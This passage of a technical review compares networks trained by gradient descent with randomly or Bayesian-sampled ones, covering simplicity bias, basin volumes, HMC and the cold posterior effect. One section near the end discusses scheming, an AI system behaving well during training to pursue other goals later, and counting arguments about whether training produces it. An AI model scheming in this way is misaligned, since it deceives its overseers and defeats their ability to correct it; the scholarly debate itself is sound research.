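| MNIST, wider | 1.71 → 2.08 | 1.65 → 1.80 |
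| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 → 1.39 | 1.56 → 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 → 1.19 | 1.35 → 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 → 1.56 | 1.62 → 1.58 |

On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls in every case, so the advantage of gradient descent shrinks by either measure. On MNIST the ratio rises in five of six cases. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because the SGD results varied a lot between runs. For example, the deeper network trained on 30 MNIST images scored 46.2% with a spread of 10.1 points.

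Doubling the training data did not make up for the lack of gradient descent. In all six combinations of dataset and network, sampled networks that fit 600 training images did worse than networks trained by gradient descent on 300, whether the training used full batches or small ones. The gap does narrow, but these results give little reason to think it will close soon.

### How typical trained networks are

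The peak in the density of fitting networks also became narrower as the training set grew, for every network and dataset. Near a peak at Q*, the curve is roughly a parabola,

log g(n, Q) ≈ log g(n, Q*) − c · (Q − Q*)² / 2,

which makes the test accuracies of sampled networks follow a bell curve with variance 1/c. Pakman and colleagues found that the curvature c increased with the amount of data, so sampled networks became more alike.

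For the base network with 600 MNIST images, nearly all the networks that fit them have a test error of around 25%, so the volume hypothesis is true if the acceptable error is 30% and false if it is 20%.

Trained networks, with an error of 11.5%, are far out in the tail. Pakman and colleagues describe the typical fitting network as approaching SGD's performance as data increases, and the gap in percentage points does shrink. But a given gap is more unusual when the peak is narrower, so if the gap and the peak's width both halved, trained networks would be just as exceptional among fitting networks as before.

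### Width and depth in the binary networks

Extra width usually made sampled networks slightly more accurate. Going from 64 to 128 hidden units raised their accuracy by about two points on MNIST at every training set size. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points with 30 images and 0.8 with 600, and lowered it by 0.1 with 300. These results differ slightly from Peleg and Hein's finding that width mostly had no effect on sampled networks.

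SGD gained more from width than sampling did, as it had in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The gap between sampling and SGD was larger for the wider network in five of six settings, and with 300 Fashion-MNIST images it grew from 7.3 to 14.9 points. The gap between sampling and full-batch training was smaller for the wider network at all three training-set sizes on MNIST, but larger at all three on Fashion-MNIST. These results are weak evidence about any trend because they cover only two widths.

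Both versions of gradient descent did worse with the deeper network in every setting, while sampling did slightly better with 30 images and slightly worse with 600. The gap between sampling and full-batch training was therefore smaller for the deeper network in all six settings. Peleg and Hein had found that depth was harmful overall, and attributed this to the architecture rather than the optimiser. Pakman and colleagues suspect that the particular networks and datasets explain such differences, which seems plausible because their extra layer has so few weights.

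### Experiments in which sampling won

Physicists at City University of Hong Kong had meanwhile found cases where random sampling generalises better than gradient descent. The earliest is in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022). The task was to tell apart two arms of a spiral, given 40 points in a plane. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and between 116 and 258 weights in total. The prior was uniform over a box whose sides shrink as the network gets wider, as in Kaiming scaling.

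Zhang used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate the volume V(L, Q) of weight settings with training loss L and test accuracy Q. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy. For each L, he then calculated the average test accuracy

(sum over Q of Q · V(L, Q)) / (sum over Q of V(L, Q)),

which is the expected accuracy of a network drawn at random from all those with that training loss. It came to between 83% and 87%, depending on the network and the loss. Networks trained with Adam to the same losses averaged only 71–78%.

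Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks, including recognising MNIST digits and predicting house prices. Their walk treats the weights as moving particles and steers them using the slope of the loss, which explores faster than flipping or nudging weights at random. The algorithm still estimates volumes, so the result doesn't have the bias of an optimiser that uses the same slopes. They found that networks from the largest volume at a given low training loss generally did better than trained ones, and they call this the high-entropy advantage.

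On MNIST, Yang and colleagues used 250 training images and a network with only 362 weights. Sampled networks reached a test accuracy of about 76%, and networks trained with SGD reached about 68%. Sampling had a larger advantage in narrow networks. In a regression task on spiral data, which compared sampling with Adam, the advantage disappeared at a width of 1,000 units. For house prices, it had nearly disappeared at a width of 100.

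### Why the results disagree

Pakman and colleagues began their study to explain this conflict. They noted that Yang and colleagues had used more training data than Peleg and Hein, and suggested that sampling catches up as data increases. Their own results partly fit this explanation, since the gap in points narrowed.

The amount of data can't fully explain why the results differ. Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images, close to the 300 in Pakman and colleagues' middle setting, yet sampling was about 8 points ahead of SGD in one study and 6 to 15 points behind in the other. Sampling was also ahead in Zhang's study, which used just 40 training points, but those points lay in a plane, which 40 points cover far better than they cover the space of possible images.

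The networks differed much more than the training sets did. Pakman and colleagues' base network has 210 times as many weights as the one Yang and colleagues used for MNIST. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, widening the network removed the advantage of sampling, which agrees with Peleg and Hein's results on width. Gradient descent may have difficulty training a very narrow network well, and sampling does not have that difficulty.

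Zhang's results also suggest that sampling may do worse in wide networks. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the distribution of test accuracy peaked at a lower value for wider networks, which Zhang called counter-intuitive and did not explain. It peaked at a higher value for deeper networks, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

The studies also define fitting differently. Peleg and Hein's version of G&C and Pakman and colleagues' count both accept any network that classifies every training point correctly. Zhang's comparison with trained networks instead fixes the training loss at a low value. With weights confined to a box, a network can reach a very low loss only if its outputs for the two classes are far apart on every training point. Sampling at that loss therefore selects networks with wide gaps, which SGD produces by continuing to train after it has fitted the data.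 This would help sampled networks, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

Binary weights make the studies even harder to compare, because training them requires a workaround that may itself reduce accuracy. Width has the most direct support of the possible explanations, because Yang and colleagues varied it within a task and saw the advantage of sampling disappear.

### The volume around a single trained network

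Another group of experiments measures the region around one trained network, often called its basin. In two dimensions, the area of a region around a point is the average of πr² over all directions, where r is the distance to the edge. In a weight space with N dimensions, the corresponding formula is

volume = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of r^N over all directions).

To estimate it, one picks random directions and moves along each until the loss exceeds a threshold. This covers only the part of the region that straight lines from the centre can reach without crossing the edge. The average is also very hard to estimate when N is large, because the longest distances dominate it. In the small network that Scherlis and Belrose tested, which has 4,810 weights, a direction in which the distance r is 1% longer contributes about 10²¹ times as much to the average, and a few hundred random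 directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones.

Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple estimate is therefore usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improved it by sampling flatter directions more often, using the Adam optimiser's record of past gradients to identify them, and correcting for the uneven sampling. The improved estimate is correct on average and never negative, so the probability that it is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. The larger of two estimates is therefore usually the better one.

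They also replaced the loss threshold with a limit on how far the network's output probabilities may change, and measured probability under the Gaussian distribution that supplies the starting weights instead of geometric volume. They used this measure to compare an ordinary image classifier with 3.4 million weights with one trained to do badly on a separate set of images, as Huang and colleagues had done with house numbers. The region around the network trained to do badly ended up smaller, but it had been larger for much of training. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the two networks' results on new images diverged strongly.

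These comparisons suggest why training doesn't normally produce such a bad network. But the volume hypothesis concerns the total volume of good and bad networks that fit the data, not the size of individual regions. Suppose there is one bad region with a prior probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10²⁰ good regions with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ each. The bad region is ten billion times as large as any good one, but the good regions together have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so G&C would almost always return a good network. If the good and bad regions were swapped, it would almost always return a bad one.

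Networks in a large basin of low training loss need not generalise well either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images with networks trained on only 60 of them. Both kinds fit the 60 images, but the region in which the loss on those images stays low was larger around the networks trained on only 60. Those networks had a test accuracy of about 68%, compared with 98% for the others.

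The same pattern appeared in modular arithmetic, where a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply and the basin shrank. When the training set was larger, ordinary training sometimes found smaller basins than training on even more data did. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that many small basins may together take up more volume than a few large ones, but it doesn't count the basins.

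The reverse inference, from a large total to a large basin, is just as uncertain. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used Yang and colleagues' sampling method to obtain a one-layer transformer (a language-model-style network) that had learned addition modulo 67. Both this network and one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, labelled every test example correctly. Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks further until they had also memorised 500 examples with random inputs and labels. The sampled network still scored about 95% on the original test, and the AdamW-trained network scored about 75%.

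They attribute the difference to a larger basin around the sampled network. But their sampling method measures the total volume of all networks with a given training loss and test accuracy, which may be spread over many separate regions. The ten repetitions also started from the same sampled network and the same trained network, so they show how much the added noise matters, not how much networks of each kind vary. The result does show that a sampled and a trained network can have identical test accuracy but respond very differently to further training.

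## How often training and sampling find the same function

Two networks can have the same test accuracy and still mislabel different images, so some researchers compare the individual labels that gradient descent and random sampling produce, as well as average accuracy. They fix a training set and a test set, and represent each network that fits the training data by the list of labels it gives to the test images. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Weight settings that produce the same list count as one function. The researchers then compare how often SGD ends at a given function with how often a draw from the posterior produces it.

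### How random weights divide among functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced this view in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's weights with the function it produces. They wanted to know how evenly random weights spread over the possible functions.

A single unit with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to work out by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if

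x·a + y·b + z > 0

and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 functions. Suppose the prior draws x, y and z uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit computes AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1) when

x + z < 0, y + z < 0 and x + y + z > 0.

These conditions force z to be negative. If z = −c, the pairs (x, y) that satisfy them form a triangle with area c²/2. Adding up these areas for c from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 1/6. The whole cube of weights has volume 8, so a random unit computes AND with probability 1/48. A commenter on the blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated this figure and two others, and the same method gives the rest:

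| Function | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 13/48 |
| AND; its opposite, NAND | 1/48 |
| Ten others, including OR | 2/48 |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1); its opposite | 0 |

Now suppose the training data contain every input except (1, 1), and all three labels are 1. Only "always 1" and NAND fit these data. Picking one of these functions at random would give each a probability of one half. G&C picks weight settings at random instead, so it returns "always 1" with probability 13/14, or about 93%.

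Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew its weights ten billion times and counted the functions that came up. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability close to

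1 / (128 · ln 2 · r),

which gives the most common one about 1% of all draws. If this formula holds for the functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The shape and scale of the prior had very little effect on this curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that adding weights should change little once a network can express nearly every function. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's later finding that extra width hardly affected sampled networks.

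### Simple functions are more common

The common functions in this experiment were also simple. To score a function's complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote its 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and applied the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which underlies many file compressors. The algorithm cuts the string into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. A regular string therefore has few words. The score is

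K = log₂(128) × number of words = 7 × number of words,

where the number of words is the average for the string read forwards and backwards. The string 010101… splits into 0, 1 and one long word that repeats the pattern, so it scores 21. A constant function scores 7 by definition, and a function with 12 words scores 84.

Every function that came up often had a low score. The explanation they offer is a bound from algorithmic information theory,

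P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it does not guarantee that simple ones are. The experiments have to establish that there is a bias at all.

In the underlying theory, K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No algorithm can compute this in general, and the Lempel-Ziv score detects only some kinds of regularity. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objected to this mismatch, and Chris Mingard, who led the later experiments, agreed there that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure. Still, Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with several other scores, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

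They also found that random networks produced simpler functions as the number of hidden layers increased from two to five and then eight. Peleg and Hein had suggested that deeper random networks overfit because their functions are more complex. This result is evidence against that explanation, at least for binary inputs, and fits better with the alternative that deeper random networks more often give every input the same label.

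A bias that suits the data also limits the error of sampled networks. Let p be the probability that a random network fits all m training examples, and let ε be the average test error of networks drawn by G&C. A PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the average error of randomly chosen predictors, guarantees that

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated p and obtained a bound of 13.4%. Working backwards, p was roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, whereas coin flips would match all the labels with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Networks trained with SGD had a test error of 2.3%. The theorem therefore shows that sampled networks do far better than chance, but they could still make nearly six times as many mistakes as trained ones.

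To apply the bound to trained networks, they had to assume that SGD picks fitting weights almost as if at random. They tested this on the seven-input network, using 118 of the 128 possible inputs as training data. Plain SGD failed to fit the data, so they used Adam and a version of SGD that concentrates on examples the network gets wrong. If these methods found a function often, it also tended to have high posterior probability. But the match became much weaker when they reduced the scale of the prior tenfold. They left open whether the assumption holds.

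### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) took up that question in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, with larger networks and real data. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits from 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times, each time from new random weights, and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training mistakes. They identified the function each run found by the network's labels for 100 test images. The SGD probability of a function is the fraction of runs that found it.

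G&C could never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used the Gaussian process limit for the posterior. They treated the two classes as the numbers −1 and 1 and conditioned the Gaussian process on outputs close to these values for the training images. This gives more weight to functions with a smaller squared error on those images, without setting a hard limit on the error. They then drew outputs for the test images from this posterior a million times and used the sign of each output as the label.

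The same few dozen of the 10³⁰ possible functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process posterior. A function's probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten.

Average test errors were also close in the experiments that used this regression method:

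| Task | Network | Trained error | Sampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 test images | Fully connected | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST, 50 test images | Fully connected | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| Film reviews | LSTM (reads text in order) | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| Radar signals | Fully connected | 4.59% | 5.41% |

On Fashion-MNIST, both methods produced the same function more than 99% of the time. In the two MNIST rows, sampling did better on one set of test images and SGD on the other, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of images. With 50 or 100 test images, these differences are too small to establish which method generalises better.

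Mingard and colleagues explain the match in terms of volume in weight space. A function occupying a large volume tends to have a large basin of attraction, meaning that training leads to it from many starting points. The volume and the basin need not be equal in size, but if two functions' volumes differ by a factor of 10²⁰, the one with the larger volume will probably have the larger basin too, whatever else influences the optimiser.

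This argument should fail when volumes differ less, and they tested that by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. The trained networks then had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the sampled ones. Training also found the functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at functions that sampling had found.

The two methods overlapped more when there was more training data. With 1,000 MNIST images, only about 40% of the probability for Adagrad, a variant of SGD, was on functions that also appeared among the posterior draws. With larger training sets, the overlap was nearly complete. Some of this increase would occur even if the two distributions were identical, because a small training set leaves many functions that each come up rarely, so two finite samples share fewer of them.

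### The effect of batch size and optimiser

Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences between SGD and sampling "second order". They measured them by changing the training settings while keeping the network, the training data and the posterior the same. These are the test errors on MNIST with the usual classification loss:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
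| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, with steps four times as large | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Adadelta and RMSprop are further variants of SGD. The probabilities of functions under every optimiser still correlated strongly with the posterior. But the highest error in the table is 2.6 times the lowest, so a strong correlation does not rule out a large effect of the optimiser on generalisation.

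There is no general rule about which settings help. Larger batches gave worse results with the classification loss and better ones with squared error. On this task, training for 64 more passes after the network had fitted the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and made Adam more like a sampler, bringing its function probabilities closer to the posterior.

### How large a gap the agreement allows

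Two methods can have different test errors even when their probabilities of finding the same functions match on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. Suppose a network mislabels each of 100 test images independently with probability q. (Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, although some images were much harder than others.) The network labels every image correctly with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, and mislabels one particular image and no others with probability q(1 − q)⁹⁹.

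| Error rate q | All correct | One particular mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.27% |
| 3.7% | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 17.2% | 0.0000006% | 0.0000001% |

Doubling the error from 1% to 2% changes these probabilities by less than a factor of three, which would look like close agreement. The last two rows use the average errors that Peleg and Hein found for trained and sampled networks on 16 images. A gap that large would change the probability of a perfect score more than a millionfold, and Mingard and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed it. Their results therefore conflict with a large gap on the tasks they studied.

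Two differences could explain why they found no such gap. They used hundreds of times as many training images as Peleg and Hein, and they normally stopped training as soon as the network fitted the data, which gives SGD little time to push the network's outputs further apart.

Their regression posterior may also help the sampled networks generalise. It lets each training output vary around −1 or 1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so it favours networks that separate the classes clearly, as sampling at a fixed low loss did in Zhang's study.

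Mingard and colleagues ran G&C itself only on the seven-input Boolean problem, with 32 training inputs and ten billion draws. The probabilities of SGD and G&C finding each function were correlated there too. But with the classification loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as G&C did. They call this difference small relative to the whole range of probabilities, but acknowledge that it can significantly change the average test error when one function dominates.

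The results for the larger networks also depend on how accurate the Gaussian process approximation is. Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared it with random finite networks on ten MNIST images and found very good agreement, but ten images are a much weaker test than a posterior conditioned on 10,000. The classification loss required a further approximation, which tended to make the posterior probabilities too low. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying them by a constant, which was 3.59 for the main MNIST network and about 115,000 for the film reviews. The corrected results can show which functions are more probable than others, but they are weak evidence about whether the two methods give a function the same probability.

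The method also works best on easy tasks. A million runs are only enough to measure the probability of functions that come up repeatedly, and doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, so the test sets have to be small and the networks accurate. Two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will then mostly produce the same functions, even if they work very differently. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may matter more on tasks with higher error.

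### Networks without a strong simplicity bias

If a bias towards simple functions explains why networks generalise, weakening that bias should make them generalise worse. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this test because the scale of their prior hardly affects the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs. With large enough weights, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can receive unrelated labels.

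They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the Boolean problem and tested them on the other 64. Networks that started with weights eight times as large as the others' did much worse when the target function was simple. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while networks with the smaller weights usually learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

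The bias toward simple functions has to be very strong because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 appear about 1,000 times as often as functions of complexity 20. In the network with large weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, yet random draws produced mostly complex ones.

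Larger weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments changed both the prior and the starting point of SGD, and Peleg and Hein found that large starting weights can harm SGD even when the sampled networks stay the same. For the Boolean problem, however, Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior from the prior and the data, without an optimiser. This posterior shifted towards complex functions much as the trained networks did, so the weaker simplicity bias probably explains a good part of the decline in generalisation.

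This is good evidence that networks need a suitable architectural bias to generalise, and that SGD can't fully make up for a poor one. It doesn't establish how much SGD adds when the bias is good. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve one that already does. The performance of Peleg and Hein's sampled networks is consistent with an architectural answer to the first question, and SGD's advantage over those networks concerns the second. The 2025 study accepts that SGD may contribute its own biases, particularly by adapting the hidden layers to the data.

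### Counting arguments about training

The evidence on function probabilities is also relevant to a dispute about scheming, in which an AI system would behave well during training so that it could pursue other goals later. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a counting argument as inferring that X is more likely than Y because there are many more Xs, absent a strong reason to expect Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than not. Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts overfitting, since far more functions overfit than generalise. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they criticise, replied that he finds a looser version more convincing, in which the many ways to scheme only make scheming a serious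 possibility. Belrose and Pope think their objection defeats that version too. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith cites Mingard and colleagues' work as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions, which might in turn favour schemers with simple goals, though he says he has not examined it in depth. The very unequal probabilities of functions support Belrose and Pope's case against treating all functions as equally likely. But those probabilities do not rule out an argument that counts weight settings, because sampled networks generalise too. The more SGD departs from random sampling, the less either side can infer about what training will produce from a count of weight settings or from the simplicity of random networks. None of these experiments measured goals, so applying them to scheming requires a further assumption.

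## Posterior sampling in large and infinitely wide networks

Mingard and colleagues replaced the posterior of a finite network with its infinite-width limit. Markov chains can sample the finite network's posterior directly, and researchers have used them on networks with millions of weights. Most of these studies report the accuracy of predictions averaged over many samples, not of single samples. They also weight networks by their loss instead of admitting only those that fit the training data, so a sample may still mislabel some images.

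### Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Markov chain is a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. With the right rule for the steps, it eventually spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The posterior density here is

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−U(θ) / T), with U(θ) = −log p(labels | θ) − log p(θ).

The first term of U is the classification loss summed over the training set, and the second comes from the prior. As before, T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. But T now divides the prior term too, so lowering T both narrows the prior and gives the data more weight.

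Langevin dynamics treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface of height U. Friction slows the particle down and random kicks keep it moving. In its simplest form, the version that Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) use in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* repeats two updates:

m ← (1 − hγ) · m − h · ∇U(θ) + √(2γhT) · ξ

θ ← θ + h · m

Here m is the particle's momentum, h is the step size, γ is the friction and ξ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. At T = 0 the noise disappears, leaving SGD with momentum, a standard variant of SGD in which each step keeps part of the previous one.

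Wenzel and colleagues estimate the slope ∇U from small batches and take steps of finite size, and both make the samples slightly inaccurate. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the whole training set and corrects for the step size. At T = 1, it works like this:

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Let it roll without friction for many small steps.
3. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U + |m|²/2 is the particle's total energy. Otherwise, keep the old weights.

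A perfectly simulated particle would conserve its energy, so HMC rejects samples only because the simulation moves in finite steps. HMC takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed the slope on the full training set 70,248 times for each sample of an image classifier. One sample took about an hour on 512 specialised processors.

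### Checking whether a chain has converged

A chain samples each region in proportion to its posterior probability only in the long run. Nobody can tell from the chain alone how long that takes, because it may not yet have visited a region that contains most of the probability. Researchers therefore start several chains from different weights and check whether they agree. A common measure, R̂, is roughly the variance of a quantity with all chains combined, divided by its average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers about the same range as the combined chains.

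In Izmailov and colleagues' image experiment, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images. It was very large for some weights, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. This difference may be harmless, since reordering the m units of a hidden layer along with their weights gives m! settings that compute the same function. Agreement on predictions matters more for generalisation than agreement on weights, but all the chains could still have missed the same region.

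Wenzel and colleagues checked, among other things, whether the momenta had the distribution that theory predicts. This check can reveal inaccurate steps, but not whether the sampler has missed a region of the posterior. Their sampler also agreed closely with HMC on networks with ten units per layer, but those networks are far easier to explore than the ones they wanted to study.

### The cold posterior effect

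Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a text classifier for film reviews. For the ResNet, they averaged the predictions of 27 samples. At temperature T = 1, this average did worse on test images than one network trained with SGD, which labelled 92.22% of them correctly. Below T = 0.1 the average improved markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 it did better than the single trained network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

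An average that loses to a single trained network is bad news for a typical sample. If p is the probability that a sample gives to the correct label, then

−log(average of p) ≤ average of (−log p).

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction and the right side is the average loss of the individual samples. So if the averaged prediction has a higher loss than the trained network, the samples do too on average. Averaging over more samples would not have solved the problem, because T = 1 was still worse than lower temperatures when Wenzel and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many samples.

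A short calculation suggests why single samples do badly at T = 1. Suppose U rises as aw²/2 when the weights move a distance w away from a minimum in some direction. The posterior then makes w Gaussian with variance T/a, so this direction adds (a/2) · (T/a) = T/2 to U on average, whatever the value of a. If 40,000 training images constrain 20,000 such directions, a sample at T = 1 has an extra loss of 10,000 in total, or 0.25 per image, compared with 0.025 per image at T = 0.1. Gradient descent has no deliberately added noise of this kind, so it can get much closer to the minimum.

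The effect also grew with network size. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as Wenzel and colleagues increased either width or depth. This resembles Peleg and Hein's finding that the gap grew with width, but Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a variance of 1 at every width instead of using Kaiming scaling.

The gap between sampling and SGD did not change consistently with the amount of training data. For the ResNet, the average at T = 1 got worse only gradually as the training set shrank, while the test loss of SGD rose steeply. For film reviews, shrinking the training set hurt sampling more than SGD.

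Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether sampling destroys something useful in SGD's starting weights. They trained the ResNet with SGD, switched to sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD. The resulting single network recovered the accuracy of ordinary SGD training. Peleg and Hein later found the same when they started SGD from networks found by G&C.

### What averaging hides

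Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on similar networks at T = 1 and came to a much more favourable conclusion about sampling. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or shifted ones. Three chains produced 720 samples. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network trained with SGD | 83.44% |
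| Average of 50 networks trained with SGD | 88.49% |
| Average of HMC samples | 89.64% |

The HMC average is 6.2 points ahead of the single trained network, but averaging trained networks closes about 5 points of that gap. The HMC average still makes about 10% fewer mistakes than the average of trained networks, although it includes many more networks.

One HMC sample does worse than one network trained with SGD. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the samples' higher training loss, and say that averaging the samples more than makes up for it on ordinary test images. But when the researchers added strong noise to MNIST test images, a network trained with SGD labelled nearly 60% correctly and a single HMC sample about 20%. Averaging could not close this gap, though sampling at T = 0.001 did.

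Predictions can also differ sharply between individual samples. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC chain alternated between samples that gave the correct label almost all the probability and samples that gave it almost none. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that these differences explain why the scale of the prior hardly mattered in their experiments. A wide prior may make individual networks overconfident, but their average can still be accurate. The average beat the single SGD network at every prior scale they tested, although very narrow priors made it worse. Its accuracy is weak evidence about how a typical sample depends on the prior.

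Here, as in Peleg and Hein's results, a single sampled network generalises worse than a trained one. But the HMC samples also fit the training data less well, so these results don't show how sampling and gradient descent would compare if both fit the data equally well. Comparisons using G&C are fairer in this respect, but they have been made on far smaller problems.

### What causes the cold posterior effect

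Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation. They also compared batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately. The table gives the accuracy of averages over samples:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
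|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Separate | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Separate | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling improved accuracy only with data augmentation. Without augmentation, cooling lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.4 points, perhaps because colder samples are more alike, so averaging them helps less. With batch normalisation, augmentation improved the average by half a point at T = 1 and by nearly six points at T = 0.1.

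A likely reason is that the sampler counts each training image once, no matter how many altered copies the network sees. The copies add information, so the posterior should be narrower than the formula makes it. But Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that counting every copy as a new example would overstate the evidence, because the copies are not independent of the original.

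Miscounting affects sampling much more than gradient descent. Multiplying U by ten does not move its minimum, but it makes the posterior much narrower. If miscounting is the reason sampling does poorly at T = 1, then T = 1 gives the data too little weight, and the poor results are not evidence that gradient descent chooses better among networks that fit the data.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) proposes that curated labels could have a similar effect. The people who build a dataset may keep only images with clear labels. Suppose S people label an image independently and it stays in the dataset only if they all choose y. The probability of this is p(y | x)^S, so the label should count S times. An ordinary classification loss counts it once, so the posterior gives the data too little weight, and a temperature of 1/S on the loss would correct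 this.

If the prior gives most of its probability to unsuitable functions, gradient descent has a real advantage over sampling from that prior, though a better prior might remove that advantage. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random ResNets from their Gaussian prior, a typical one assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to a few classes. Priors with Kaiming scaling gave similar results, and changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect.

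All three explanations have some support. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation, artificial curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone. But they did not find the effect in a real curated dataset, which weakens the case for curation as the usual cause. They concluded that the effect probably has no single cause or simple fix.

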